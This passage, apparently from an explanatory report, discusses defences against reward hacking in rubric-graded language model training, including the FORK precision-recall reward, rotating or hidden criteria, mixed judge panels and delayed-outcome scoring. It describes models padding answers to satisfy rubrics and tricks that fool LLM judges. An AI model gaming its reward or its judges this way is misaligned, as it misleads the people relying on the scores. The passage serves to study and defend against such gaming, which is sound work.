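**Penalties for vagueness and padding** work best when they affect the whole score. The researchers behind *Eat Your Precision* first tried adding two criteria to a medical rubric, asking that every part of the answer be necessary and correct. They compared this with their own reward, called FORK. FORK combines recall, the weighted share of the rubric that an answer satisfies, with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. In the simplest version,

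reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 90% and a precision of 10% scores only 0.18, so the model can't make up for padding by covering more of the rubric. A model that took no part in the training, GPT-5.4, graded the results:

| Training | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
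| Rubric with two extra criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

The two extra criteria hardly helped, probably because the many others outweighed them. FORK kept most of the gain in recall and produced answers that the judge usually preferred. But it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. If no criterion covered other changes in the comparison city, a sentence reporting that a rail line opened there in the same year would count as padding.

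Rewarding more facts is not a good substitute. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave detail more weight, their model wrote 88% more factual claims, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time. Penalising unusual answers, as *From Curiosity to Caution* does, protects against strange tricks but could also penalise an original analysis.

**Hidden or rotating criteria** make a rubric harder to learn. Rubric Dropout provides direct evidence for rotation, though rotation only slowed the decline. Hiding criteria should help more if analysts can't guess them, so it would do little for generic ones such as clarity. Once a developer chooses between models by their scores on the hidden criteria, those scores also become a target.

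**Mixed judges** help if the judges have different weaknesses. If a trick fools each of three judges 10% of the time, it fools all three only once in 1,000 attempts when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they share the weakness. The formula that Liu and colleagues discovered worked on two judges, but both came from OpenAI, so it is unclear how well it would work on a more varied panel. A varied panel also doesn't fix weak coverage. The three judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues came from different companies, and they still preferred the padded answers with the rubric in front of them.

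Scoring against delayed outcomes is the best protection against persuasion, and a council could cover more of what matters to it by keeping a long private list of things it wants to know, such as traffic on the ring road, bus delays and revenue. After the analyst submits the memo, the council would draw ten items at random, ask a reader to forecast them using only the memo, and score the forecasts a year later. Vague sentences would not help the reader, and the analyst could not prepare only for easy questions. None of the experiments above tests this combination, and it still would not test whether the charge is fair.
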